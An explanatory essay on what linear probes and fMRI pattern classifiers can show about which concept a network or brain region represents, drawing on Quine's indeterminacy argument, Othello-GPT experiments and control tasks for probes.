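# Whether a probe shows which of several co-extensive concepts a network represents

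## What a probe result says when two concepts fit the same examples

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. For a given input (and, in a language model, a given position in the text), each layer computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance, so researchers who want to explain what a trained network does look for links between activations and human concepts, such as whether an image shows an animal or whether a statement is true. One of the main methods is probing, in which a researcher labels a set of examples by the concept and trains a small separate classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier does well, researchers often conclude that the network "represents" the concept. That conclusion is shaky whenever a different concept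 would have given the same examples the same labels.

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted simple classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points, which take readings without changing the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces the practice to two earlier studies, from 2015, that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

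Belinkov's review also describes probing in general terms. A model *f*, trained on an original dataset, produces an activation at layer *l* for each input. A probe *g* maps that activation to a property *z*. The researcher trains and tests *g* on a second dataset, in which each input is labeled with its value of *z*. Probing performance then depends on the probe, the model and the two datasets, and the concept affects it only through the labels in the second dataset.

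### The linear probe and its score

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the activation, *w* a list of weights of the same length, *b* a constant, and *s* the score. The probe predicts that the concept applies when the score is high. Researchers usually find *w* and *b* by logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability and chooses the values that maximize the probability of the correct labels. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum. A cruder method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and uses the difference as *w*.

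The researcher then tests the probe on held-out examples, ones that played no part in the fitting. An activation can have thousands of entries, and with that many weights a probe can simply memorise its training labels. (A further check, selectivity, compares the probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on random ones.)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Unlike accuracy, it needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", and it depends only on the order of the scores, not the distances between them. Chance level is 0.5. Suppose three positives score 6, 6 and 15, and three negatives score −6, −6 and −15. The positive scores higher in all nine positive-negative pairs, so AUROC is 1. If one of the −6s rises to 7, that negative outranks two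 of the positives, and AUROC drops to 7/9, or about 0.78.

A probe's score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's example, can be judged high or low only against a baseline. One baseline is the score from always guessing the most common label. Another is the same probe's score on a network with random weights, which can be surprisingly high. Alain and Bengio found that, on a standard set of handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A concept is decodable, then, when a probe predicts it on held-out examples better than a stated baseline.

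### Same labels, same probe

Take training inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with activations *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ. A concept *C* gives each input a label *C*(*x*ᵢ), which is 1 or 0. Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that minimise

*L*_C(*w*, *b*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*, *C*(*x*ᵢ)) + λ‖*w*‖²

where ℓ is the penalty for a score that fits its label badly and the last term discourages large weights. Suppose a second concept *D* labels every training input as *C* does, so that *D*(*x*ᵢ) = *C*(*x*ᵢ) for all *i*. Put *D* in place of *C*. Every term in the sum keeps its value, whatever *w* and *b* are, so *L*_D and *L*_C are the same function, and a function has the same minimum under either name. With the logistic penalty, λ above zero and both labels present, that minimum is a single point. The "*C* probe" and the "*D* probe" have identical weights.

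If λ is zero and a probe can separate the classes perfectly, no finite weights minimize the loss, and the weights keep growing for as long as training runs. The result still holds, because two runs with the same starting point and the same order of examples have identical weights at every step. The argument applies to any fitting procedure that uses only activations and labels, whether or not the probe is linear.

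Testing on held-out examples doesn't help if the two concepts also agree on those examples, because the probe then has the same accuracy and AUROC for both. Testing helps little if they almost always agree. If *C* and *D* differ on a share ε of the test items, the probe's accuracy against *C* and its accuracy against *D* can differ by at most ε, because every other item counts the same way for both.

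A stricter definition of "linearly represented" does not settle which of the two concepts a network represents. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that researchers use the phrase too loosely for anyone to refute it, and propose a stricter definition. A feature is linearly represented at a given layer of a given model, over a given distribution of inputs, if some weights and constant keep the expected loss below a set tolerance. This makes the claim testable, but the definition treats a feature only as a function from inputs to labels, so two features that agree throughout the distribution either both satisfy it or both fail it.

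The researcher supplies the concept's name. One limitation of probing, according to Belinkov, is that someone must choose the property beforehand, usually from whatever annotated data exist. Alain and Bengio leave a blank for the concept in the question a probe answers: is there information about factor ____ in this part of the model? Researchers can fill the blank with different concepts and end up with the same dataset.

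Six images are enough to show it. The activations below are invented, and have two entries each to keep the sums short.

| Image | Living? | Small? | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 1 | (3, 2) | 6 |
| Sparrow | 1 | 1 | (2, 3) | 6 |
| Beetle | 1 | 1 | (4, 4) | 15 |
| Lorry | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | −6 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | −6 |
| Cathedral | 0 | 0 | (−1, −1) | −15 |

The three animals have an average activation of (3, 3) and the other three images an average of (0, 0). The difference gives *w* = (3, 3), and *b* = −9 puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. A biologist who labelled the images "living" would obtain exactly these weights and an AUROC of 1. So would an engineer who labelled them "small". Each could publish a direction in activation space with a name on it, and the names would disagree about elephants, but the set contains no elephant. (The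 pair living/small comes from a thought experiment that applies an argument of the philosopher W. V. Quine to pattern analysis.)

### Three claims in one sentence

"The model represents *C*" can mean at least three things:

- *C* is decodable from the activations.
- This probe's score tracks *C*, and not something else that tends to go with *C*.
- The network itself has a representation of *C* and uses it in producing its output.

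Decodability is the modest claim, and a successful probe does establish it. It is also not exclusive. "Living" and "small" are both decodable from the six activations, and there is no conflict in saying so. The trouble starts when a reader takes the decodability of one as evidence against the other. (The opposite mistake exists too. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe whose training failed is no evidence that the information is missing.)

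The claim about tracking needs more evidence than AUROC can provide. Klein (2026) gives a short proof in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let *T* be the target concept and *N* some other attribute, each either 0 or 1, and compare the score *s*₁ = *T* with the score *s*₂ = *T* + 0.5*N*. Under *s*₂, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative at most 0.5, so the ranking is perfect and AUROC is 1, as it is for *s*₁. But *s*₂ changes by 0.5 whenever *N* changes and *T* stays the same.

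Klein then measured how often this happens. One test used restaurant reviews, with opinion of the service as the target and opinion of the food as the other attribute. The two matched in 90% of the training data. Some probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B were statistically equivalent to the best in AUROC. Among these, changing only the opinion of the food shifted the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two service classes. Across Klein's settings, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity to the other attribute ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so a higher AUROC did not reliably mean that a probe was less sensitive to that attribute.

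The competing concept may be one that nobody would think to list. For example, a probe on a model that reasons step by step may seem to show that the model has settled on its final answer early. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* suggests that the probe may instead be detecting that the model is about to write that candidate answer down.

Klein states that these measurements concern what a score tracks in the text, not what the model computes with it. The claim about use concerns that computation, and Belinkov's review explains why probing alone doesn't establish it. The researcher trains the probe after the network, and training the probe doesn't involve the network's original task. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it was useless for the network's task. Probes could still learn to predict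 the property from the activations. Lee and colleagues likewise distinguish how a representation forms (from input to activation) from how it is used (from activation to output).

Philosophers require something similar before they call a state a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature; the system must be able to use that information; using it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature; and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and about which inks the printing factory had in stock. The map represents only the streets, because its owner doesn't use it for anything related to ink.

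Yetman's condition about information cannot distinguish co-extensive concepts. Yetman measures information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and two concepts that always apply to the same cases have the same mutual information with any activation. The condition about behaviour does more to distinguish them, because "robust" behaviour must hold up under changed conditions, including ones the system never meets, so cases outside the researcher's sample count.

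Researchers have tested all three claims on a network trained on the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a grid and each move can flip the opponent's discs. Li and colleagues trained this network, Othello-GPT, to continue sequences of legal moves without ever showing it a board. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty reached only about 75% accuracy, while non-linear probes reached 98%.

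Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, fitted a linear probe only to positions with black to move, and accuracy became nearly perfect. In those positions, "this disc is black" and "this disc belongs to the player about to move" apply to exactly the same discs, so the result could not favour either concept. With white to move, each disc fits exactly one of the two descriptions. The same probe worked fairly well on those positions only after Nanda swapped its answers, which showed that it had been tracking ownership rather than colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, confirmed this on a larger scale, with linear probes trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reaching 99% accuracy by the middle layers.

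They also tested whether the network uses the directions the probe found. In 1,000 positions, they pushed the activations in the direction that should turn one player's disc into the other's, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the push to 0.10 with it. This is strong evidence that the network uses these directions, but not that it always relies on them. Late in the game, it often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it also has some shortcut.

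### How far the two concepts agree

How hard it is to rule out a rival depends on where its disagreements with the target concept lie, if there are any.

In the mildest case, two concepts agree only in the sample. Elephants and thimbles would separate the concepts in the six-image example, but the sample left them out. Nanda's black-to-move positions are the same kind of case. Klein shows that a lopsided sample can also make a probe for one concept depend on another that is naturally unrelated to it. In Amazon product reviews, writers refer to themselves in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones, so self-reference and sentiment are almost unrelated. Klein resampled the reviews so that self-reference went with negative sentiment 90% of the time. Adding or removing an "I" or a "my" then typically moved the sentiment score of the better probes by 12–17% of the gap between the classes.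 Negation words, which do go with negative reviews in natural data, moved the score by only 5–6% under the same resampling. The training set produced the dependence, and training on a balanced set mostly removed it.

Other concepts agree across natural data with rare exceptions. Among mammals and birds, "is a mammal" and "bears live young" differ only on the platypus and the echidnas. A random collection of a thousand animal photographs may well contain none of these species. If one photograph does show one, a probe that tracked live birth perfectly would still score 99.9% as a mammal probe. Researchers therefore have to look for the exceptions deliberately to tell the two concepts apart.

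Looser associations between concepts are easier to detect but can still affect a probe's scores. In the biographies that Klein used, 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women. Klein's probes for distinguishing surgeons from nurses reached an AUROC of 0.998 on data where gender matched profession 90% of the time. Gender alone would have given 0.90, so the probes can't have been relying only on gender. Even so, among probes that performed as well as the best one, swapping the subject's gender shifted scores by roughly 10% to 40% of the gap between the two professions.

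Then there are concepts that agree under the laws of nature. The stock example is creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. Assume, as philosophers usually do, that biology permits no kind of animal with one and not the other. No field trip will then turn up an exception, although there is nothing contradictory in the idea of one. (The example works only for kinds of animal. A patient who has lost both kidneys still has a heart.)

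This barrier is lower than it looks for a language model, because the model processes texts rather than animals. "The animal had a heart but no kidneys" is an ordinary English sentence even if no such animal exists. So even when two concepts apply to exactly the same animals, a researcher can write as many sentences as the test requires in which only one of them applies. Klein's gender swaps rely on the same freedom when they change a surgeon's pronouns and first name but not the surgery. A strange enough sentence may, however, disrupt the network's processing for reasons unrelated to either concept.

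When two concepts necessarily fit the same examples, no example can separate them. Every equilateral triangle is equiangular and every equiangular triangle is equilateral, so a text that describes an exception describes something impossible. The two properties can be separated if the researcher also considers four-sided figures, since a rhombus can have equal sides and unequal angles, and a rectangle can have equal angles and unequal sides. A researcher could therefore fit a probe for "has equal sides" on triangles and test it on a rhombus. But no figure can separate "equilateral triangle" from "equiangular triangle", because both concepts apply only to triangles.

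The difficulty in all the earlier cases is underdetermination. The available evidence fits both concepts, but further examples might separate them. With the triangles, no further example could separate the two concepts, but a network might still compare sides or compare angles, and evidence about its computation could in principle show which it does. If no possible evidence could separate the two descriptions, the difficulty would be indeterminacy, and there might be no fact about which is right.

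## Quine's argument applied to pattern analysis

The best-known argument for indeterminacy is about translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate the language of a people no outsider has met, without an interpreter or a dictionary. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

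### What more questions can settle

One rabbit leaves plenty of other guesses open. "Gavagai" might mean "white", "food" or "animal". Waiting for the speaker to say more is a poor way to choose, because people volunteer one remark at a time. A speaker who uses some other word for a white goat might have been just as willing to call it "Gavagai". So the linguist has to ask. Point to the goat and say "Gavagai?" If the speaker says no, the word means neither "white" nor "animal". A bowl of berries can rule out "food" in the same way. (Recognising "yes" and "no" takes guesswork too. Quine's linguist repeats the speaker's own remarks back and notes which response usually follows.)

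Questions of this kind cannot rule out certain other guesses. "Gavagai" might apply to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are short stretches of a rabbit's existence. Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to undetached rabbit parts and to a rabbit stage, so the speaker would say yes and no on the same occasions whichever of these the word meant. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, credit Quine with the claim that the number of possible referents is infinite. According to *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014), he never says so explicitly, and his main concern was that some candidates apply to all the same stimuli as the true meaning.

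The linguist cannot separate rabbits from rabbit parts by pointing first to the ear, then to the foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" suggests one rabbit rather than two parts only if the native word that the linguist translates as "the same as" really means that. If it means "belongs to the same animal as", then "yes" is also the right answer about rabbit parts. Quine's general thesis is that two complete translation manuals can fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible, because an odd translation in one place makes up for an odd translation in another. He concluded that there is no fact about which manual is correct.

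In the terms used here, the choice between "rabbit" and "white" is underdetermined until the linguist finds a goat, while the choice between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" is, if Quine is right, indeterminate. Retellings often fail to distinguish the two cases. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares the linguist to engineers trying to work out what a machine's categories designate, and its single list of candidates includes the rabbit, its ears, and the animal in a specific position. The last of these is only underdetermined, because the linguist can rule it out by waiting for the rabbit to move.

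Quine also allowed only evidence that an observer could see in the speaker's behaviour and surroundings. Looking inside the speaker's head would be inappropriate even if it were feasible, he wrote, because a translator wants the usage that a community shares, not one person's wiring. Someone who studies a brain or a neural network has the internal measurements that Quine excluded. To apply his conclusion about words to patterns inside a brain, one therefore has to show that the internal evidence also fails to separate the candidates.

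### Probing a brain

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain activity well before anyone probed language models. A common source of data is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Multivariate pattern analysis, or MVPA, treats the readings from many voxels as one pattern and tries to predict from it what the person was looking at. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard (2021), in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, describe four stages, with living and non-living things as their example:

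1. Feature selection: researchers scan people who are looking at pictures of living and non-living things, and choose which voxels to analyse, usually from one region of the brain.
2. Pattern assembly: they collect the readings for each picture into a list of numbers, label it "living" or "non-living", and divide the lists at random into a training set and a testing set.
3. Classifier training: an algorithm, typically something close to logistic regression, learns to predict the labels in the training set.
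4. Classifier testing: the researchers check whether it also predicts the labels in the testing set, by some standard such as doing better than chance.

A linear probe follows the same procedure, with activations in place of voxel readings. The brain data are much cruder, because a typical voxel gives one averaged reading for about 630,000 neurons, whereas a researcher can read every number that an artificial network computes.

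### The decoder's dictum

Researchers often treat a successful classifier as strong evidence of what a brain region represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this the "decoder's dictum" and argue in *Decoding the Brain* that it is false. They quote several prominent neuroscientists who rely on it.

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct a reasonable case for the dictum before attacking it. On many accounts of how the brain works, a neuron reads the activity of a population of other neurons by taking a weighted sum of their signals. A linear classifier also computes a weighted sum, so if it can read a category off a pattern, a neuron presumably could too, and the information is in a form that the brain can use. Neuroscientists distrust non-linear classifiers here because a powerful enough one could extract information that is present in the brain but that the brain could never use. One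 can make a similar argument for linear probes, since the layers of an artificial network mostly begin by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's output.

Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "greedy" because these classifiers use any difference between two sets of patterns, whether or not the brain uses it. The best example is V1, an early stage of visual processing that neuroscientists understand well. Neurons in V1 encode the orientation of lines, and a classifier can predict from a scan of V1 which way the lines in a picture run. Yet the scan's voxels are too coarse to pick out the columns of neurons that encode orientation. The classifier may be using slight unevenness in how the voxels sample those columns, a bias in the way V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the picture. So even in a region that certainly represents orientation, nobody can say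 whether the classifier uses that representation.

Higher accuracy doesn't help show what a brain area represents. Seymour and colleagues classified visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area that specialises in motion, so choosing the area with the higher score would have meant choosing the wrong one. Low accuracy can also mislead, by suggesting that an area doesn't represent something when it does. Dubois and colleagues couldn't decode face identity from fMRI scans of the anterior face areas in macaques, although single-neuron recordings showed that neurons there represent it strongly.

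A better kind of evidence links the pattern to what the person does. Williams and colleagues scanned people who were telling shapes apart. They could decode the shape's category from early visual areas and from a later area, the lateral occipital cortex. Decoding from the later area worked only when the person answered correctly, while decoding from the early areas worked whether or not the answer was correct. This suggests that only the later area's information guides the answer.

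Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but don't think it is enough. Information in one brain region can correlate with behaviour because it correlates with other information that the brain actually uses. For instance, V1 activity has predicted whether people were seeing a visual illusion, although V1 mainly encodes simple features such as luminance and orientation.

Ritchie and colleagues propose adding a psychological model of how the pattern leads to a person's response. The researcher treats each pattern as a point in a space, and the model predicts behaviour from the distances between points. In one common model, items close to the boundary between two categories are hard to classify, so people should respond to them slowly. Carlson and Ritchie found in brain data that people responded faster when the pattern lay farther from the classifier's boundary. Sha and colleagues compared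 the distances between patterns with people's ratings of how similar the pictured things were. The brain areas whose distances matched the ratings seemed to arrange the pictures along a scale of animacy, with no sharp division between animate and inanimate. Ritchie and colleagues say these results show how research should proceed but are not enough to establish what the brain represents.

The repair addresses whether the brain uses the information, and it only indirectly helps to decide between rival concepts. In the six-image example, the labels "living" and "small" coincide, but the two properties can still differ in degree. For example, a beetle is smaller than a mouse but no more alive. If distances from the boundary and response times both vary with size among the living things, that favours "small". This comparison could not distinguish two concepts that also agreed in degree.

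*Does the brain represent words?* (2018) reports the same limit in language research. The researchers took several artificial networks, each designed for a different language task, and tried to decode each network's sentence representations from human brain activity. They did better than chance for all but one network. If decoding showed what the brain was doing, the brain would be performing most of these tasks at once. They concluded that the method is too weak to identify the task a person is solving or the mechanism that solves it.

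### Two neuroscientists and one set of scans

Gessell and colleagues apply Quine's argument to MVPA. In their thought experiment, a neuroscientist scans people while they judge whether pictured things are living or non-living. Her classifier succeeds, and she concludes that she has found the brain patterns that represent the two categories. She dies before reporting the result, and her protocol and analysis script are lost, leaving only the unlabelled pictures and the scans.

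A second neuroscientist finds them, notices that the pictures divide neatly into small and large things, and assumes that the experiment was about size. By coincidence, all the small things are living and all the large things are non-living. Her classifier does as well as the lost one and picks out the same brain patterns. She could claim that the patterns represent "small" and "large".

Gessell and colleagues say we cannot tell from the scans whether the pattern represents living things, small things, both or neither. They compare the classifier to an automated linguist. Each scientist's label is, in Quine's phrase, a tentative translation.

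They argue that something like this has already happened. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues used MVPA and reported distinct representations of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain. In 2012, Konkle and Oliva showed people pictures of objects that took up the same space on the retina. Activity in this region differed according to whether the real object was larger or smaller than a person. A year later, Konkle and Caramazza added animacy as a factor. So the pattern that Haxby's team assigned to bottles might represent "bottle", "bottle smaller than me" or "static bottle".

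This sequence is less damaging than the thought experiment. Bottles, scissors and shoes are all inanimate and smaller than a person, so neither size nor animacy could have distinguished them. The later studies leave open whether size or animacy is part of what the "bottle" pattern represents. "Bottle" and "bottle smaller than me" agree on nearly every bottle, but a giant bottle outside a brewery fits only the first. The region may also carry information about all three of object type, size and animacy, in which case the three studies don't conflict.

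The difficulty remains when researchers let the data supply the categories. Some methods compress brain activity into a few dimensions without using labels, and the researcher then interprets the dimensions. Gessell and colleagues cite work by Goddard and colleagues, who found that different methods of this type disagreed even when the true structure had only two or three dimensions. One reason is that a researcher can rotate many of the resulting solutions freely, and each rotation gives a new set of axes to interpret.

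### When is a mistake a mistake?

Some philosophers, including Noam Chomsky and Scott Soames, reject Quine's argument about translation. Gessell and colleagues therefore offer a related argument that doesn't depend on it. It starts from the idea that a representation can be wrong. Spots on a child's face mean measles only if the child has measles, but a fuel gauge can show petrol in an empty tank, and a thought can present a cat as a dog. If MVPA finds representations in this sense, it should be able to identify when the brain gets something wrong.

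Suppose the first neuroscientist finds a cow in her test results that the classifier sorted as "non-living", and the second finds a building façade that happens to look alive, which the classifier sorted as "small". Each calls her finding a misrepresentation. Gessell and colleagues object that each error can also be read in the other scientist's terms, with the cow mistakenly represented as "large" or the building as "living", and that nothing in the analysis favours either reading.

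The cow is a poor example because cows are large. If the pattern concerns size, the classifier's answer was correct. The table shows the two items under each scientist's reading, and a third that the façade suggests.

| Item | The classifier groups it with | If the pattern means "living" | If it means "small" | If it means "looks alive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | non-living, large things | error | correct | error |
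| Lifelike façade | living, small things | error | error | correct |

This strengthens the underlying point, because whether an answer counts as an error depends on which concept the pattern represents, so a researcher can't use a list of errors to identify that concept. It also weakens the example as a case of permanent ambiguity. A cow is a living thing that isn't small, so the two concepts no longer coincide once a cow appears in the test set. A single cow proves little, since classifiers make mistakes, but a hundred large animals grouped with the buildings would be good evidence that the pattern represents size.

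"Mistake" is also ambiguous here because either the classifier, which sorts the patterns, or the participant, who sees the pictures, can make one. Gessell and colleagues point out that a classifier can mislabel an item the participant represented correctly and correctly label one the participant got wrong.

A reviewer of their paper suggested using participants' errors. If someone takes a dog for a cat and the brain pattern resembles the usual one for cats, the pattern seems to follow what the person took the animal to be. Gessell and colleagues replied that people make errors because they are confused, tired or press the wrong button, and the researcher usually can't tell which. The few studies they knew of that included error trials gave participants only a couple of possible responses, and it is unclear whether the method would work with a larger range of stimuli. Even when the cause of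 an error is known, the error only makes the pattern on that trial match the wrong answer instead of the real animal, which leaves open which concept is involved. They concede that this reply is far from decisive and that the idea needs more research.

Error trials may help separate "living" from "small" more than this reply implies. Someone who wrongly judges a sea sponge to be non-living need not have misjudged its size. If the pattern changes along with the judgment, it probably does not represent size. It might instead reflect the response the person is about to give, so the researcher would also have to vary which button goes with which answer, which is extra but routine experimental work.

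### A teddy bear among the dogs

A defender of MVPA could drop the requirement that representations be capable of error. "The pattern represents dogs" would then mean only that the pattern reliably varies with the presence of dogs. Gessell and colleagues think classifiers can mislead even on this weaker view, because most of them choose between two classes and cannot answer "neither".

Suppose a classifier has learned to separate a participant's responses to cats from their responses to dogs. Both are living, furry household pets, so the classifier relies on a feature that differs between them. Suppose this feature is friendliness, with dogs on the friendly side and cats on the aloof side. If the participant then sees a friendly-looking teddy bear, the classifier will label the response "dog" with high confidence. If the participant sees a rabbit that is exactly as friendly as it is aloof,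 the classifier will have no basis for choosing either label, although a rabbit is much more like a dog than a teddy bear is.

A linear probe's score measures position along one direction and doesn't depend on anything at right angles to it. A score near zero may therefore belong to an item that resembles both classes or neither. Gessell and colleagues give the example of a memory experiment in which the classifier gives the same inconclusive output whether a person is recalling both of two items or neither.

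One remedy is to train the classifier with a third, neutral class. The rabbit should then look more like a dog or a cat than like the neutral items, while the teddy bear should not. Gessell and colleagues reply that the researcher still doesn't know which features set the neutral class apart. Calling the neutral items non-living applies another label from outside. Researchers could also allow "cat or dog" as an output, but then the result wouldn't show which of the two the pattern represents.

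This is another case of two concepts that agree only in the sample. "Dog" and "the friendlier kind of pet" fit the same training pictures but differ on new items, such as the teddy bear and the rabbit. In practice, a two-way probe for "dog" has learned only how dogs differ from whatever the researcher chose as the contrast, so its confidence on anything else has no clear meaning.

### Is there always another rival?

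The obvious response to the two neuroscientists is to run another experiment with large animals and small objects. Such an experiment shows that the choice between "living" and "small" was only underdetermined. Gessell and colleagues agree that running it is probably best in practice, but they reply that the argument still holds in principle, because some other category, which the third scientist may not have noticed, would always fit the new data equally well.

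That is true but not very informative. Suppose there are 1,000 possible pictures, and a concept either applies or doesn't apply to each one. An experiment with 100 of them leaves 900 unlabelled, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ ways to complete the labelling, each defining a possible concept that fits the experiment perfectly. Using another 100 pictures still leaves 2⁸⁰⁰. The researcher can rule out all the alternatives only by using every possible picture.

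Drug trials and laws of physics also face untested rivals. Quine thought that even the complete record of past and future observations would probably leave countless scientific theories tied as the best. If an untested rival were enough to defeat a claim, nearly every general claim in science would fail. Gessell and colleagues come close to accepting this when they say that their challenges probably apply to just about any neuroimaging technique. They single out MVPA because its advocates promised that it would reveal what brain regions represent.

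Nearly all of the 2⁹⁰⁰ rivals are also absurd, such as "living, except in these 431 pictures". People dismiss such candidates when they learn words. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* shows that people can learn words despite infinitely many possible meanings if they rank those meanings by plausibility, and calculates how weak the ranking can be. Ranking by plausibility is riskier with a network, because the network may have learned something that people find implausible. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures, though few people would have ranked "snow" above "wolf" as the label's meaning.

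The general reply about induction applies to more than decoding, but decoding is more exposed to Quine's challenge than most methods. A classifier will use whatever difference the pictures happen to contain, and the researcher then names that difference. Credible rival concepts are also easy to find, as the studies of object type, size and animacy show. How serious the challenge is in a given case depends on whether someone can name a rival that the network might have learned, and whether the data have already excluded it.

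The snow behind the wolves is an ordinary confound, a feature that happens to go with the label. Researchers deal with confounds by breaking the association, for example with photographs of wolves on grass. They can separate "living" from "small" in the same way, by including small living things, large living things, small objects and large objects. The comparison with Quine adds little to the usual advice in this case. Gessell and colleagues write of "gavagai" that the data underdetermine its translation "and, thus, its referent remains inscrutable". The same inference fails for "living" and "small", because the missing data are easy to collect.

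In Quine's own examples, however, two of the four groups would be empty. No picture shows a rabbit without undetached rabbit parts, or undetached rabbit parts without a rabbit, so no control experiment can separate the two concepts. Gessell and colleagues never show that interpreting a brain pattern requires choosing between concepts like these. The nearest they come is a footnote on creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys, which are the same creatures only as a matter of biology. Their argument therefore establishes underdetermination and leaves indeterminacy as a possibility.

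### Evidence from relations and from use

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) defends the opposite view, that a network's internal structure can determine what its states are about. Reading a JPEG file requires knowing its format, which is a convention. The decoders in the paper's experiments instead use the relations among a network's internal states, and they also work on networks with other architectures. The paper concludes that the decoders discover existing structure, and that this structure determines the content of the states.

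Relations of this kind could help with "living" and "small". In a network that represents living things as such, an elephant should lie closer to a mouse than a lorry does. But the most abstract form of Quine's thesis already took relations into account. He claimed that one could systematically exchange the sentences of a language for one another and preserve all their connections with each other and with what speakers perceive. If he was right, more than one interpretation can match the relations. Decoding that works across several architectures shows that the networks share a structure, but it doesn't rule out a second interpretation that fits the structure equally well.

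Robins and De Brigard (2024), in *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'*, summarise other views from the journal collection in which Gessell and colleagues published their argument. Their summary is not independent, because De Brigard is also one of the critics of MVPA. Adina Roskies is more hopeful about representational similarity analysis, a version of MVPA that compares the distances between brain patterns across people, tasks and even species. She considers it a powerful tool for studying what the brain represents when researchers combine it with other techniques, but she also identifies limits to what it can show about meaning.

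Rosa Cao, also in the collection, accepts many kinds of brain state as representations if researchers can identify them repeatedly and show that changing them alters how the whole system functions. In particular, she wants evidence that the system uses the structure a decoder has extracted. Her demand is close to that of Ritchie and colleagues, but she also requires intervention.

Gessell and colleagues also expect that good evidence of representation will require intervention, partly because correlation can't show that a pattern depends on one property and only derivatively on another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor based his account of content on this asymmetry. They doubt that better instruments will be enough without better theory. Their example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1959 finding that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to lines at particular orientations. The standard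 interpretation is that these neurons represent orientation, but according to a later theory called predictive coding, they represent the mismatch between the signal the brain expected and the one it received. The two interpretations make different predictions when an animal sees a line that it fully expects, so further experiments could again help to decide between them.

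## Control tasks: checking that the probe did not learn the labels by itself

A probe can score well because it has learned the labels by itself, rather than because the network represents any of the rival concepts. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words nearly always take the same label. If an activation merely preserves which word the network is reading, the probe can learn a list of words and their labels, such as "dog" as a noun and "the" as a determiner. It will then score well even if the network has computed nothing about grammar. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't reveal this, because they contain mostly the same words.

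Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by learning the labels itself. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio did.

### Random labels for words

The procedure for part-of-speech tagging is as follows:

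1. List every distinct word in the data. Each is a word type, so "run" counts once however often it occurs.
2. Draw a random label for each word type from the 45 labels of the real task, in proportion to how often each label really occurs.
3. Give every occurrence of a word its random label, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective both in "a long run" and in "they run".
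4. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations with these labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The label for "run" is random, so the probe has to identify the word from its activation and memorise the label assigned to it.

The probe can't remember a label for a word it never met in training. The ceiling on control accuracy is therefore the share of test words whose type occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table can reach this ceiling without learning any weights. It returns the training label for a familiar word and the most common label for any other. If a share *u* of the test words is unfamiliar and the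 most common label is right for a share *m* of them, the table's accuracy is

1 − *u*(1 − *m*)

With 3% unfamiliar words and a most common label that fits 13% of them, that makes 97.4%.

Hewitt and Liang ran the procedure on ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its initial word vectors. These are their results for the first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
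|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
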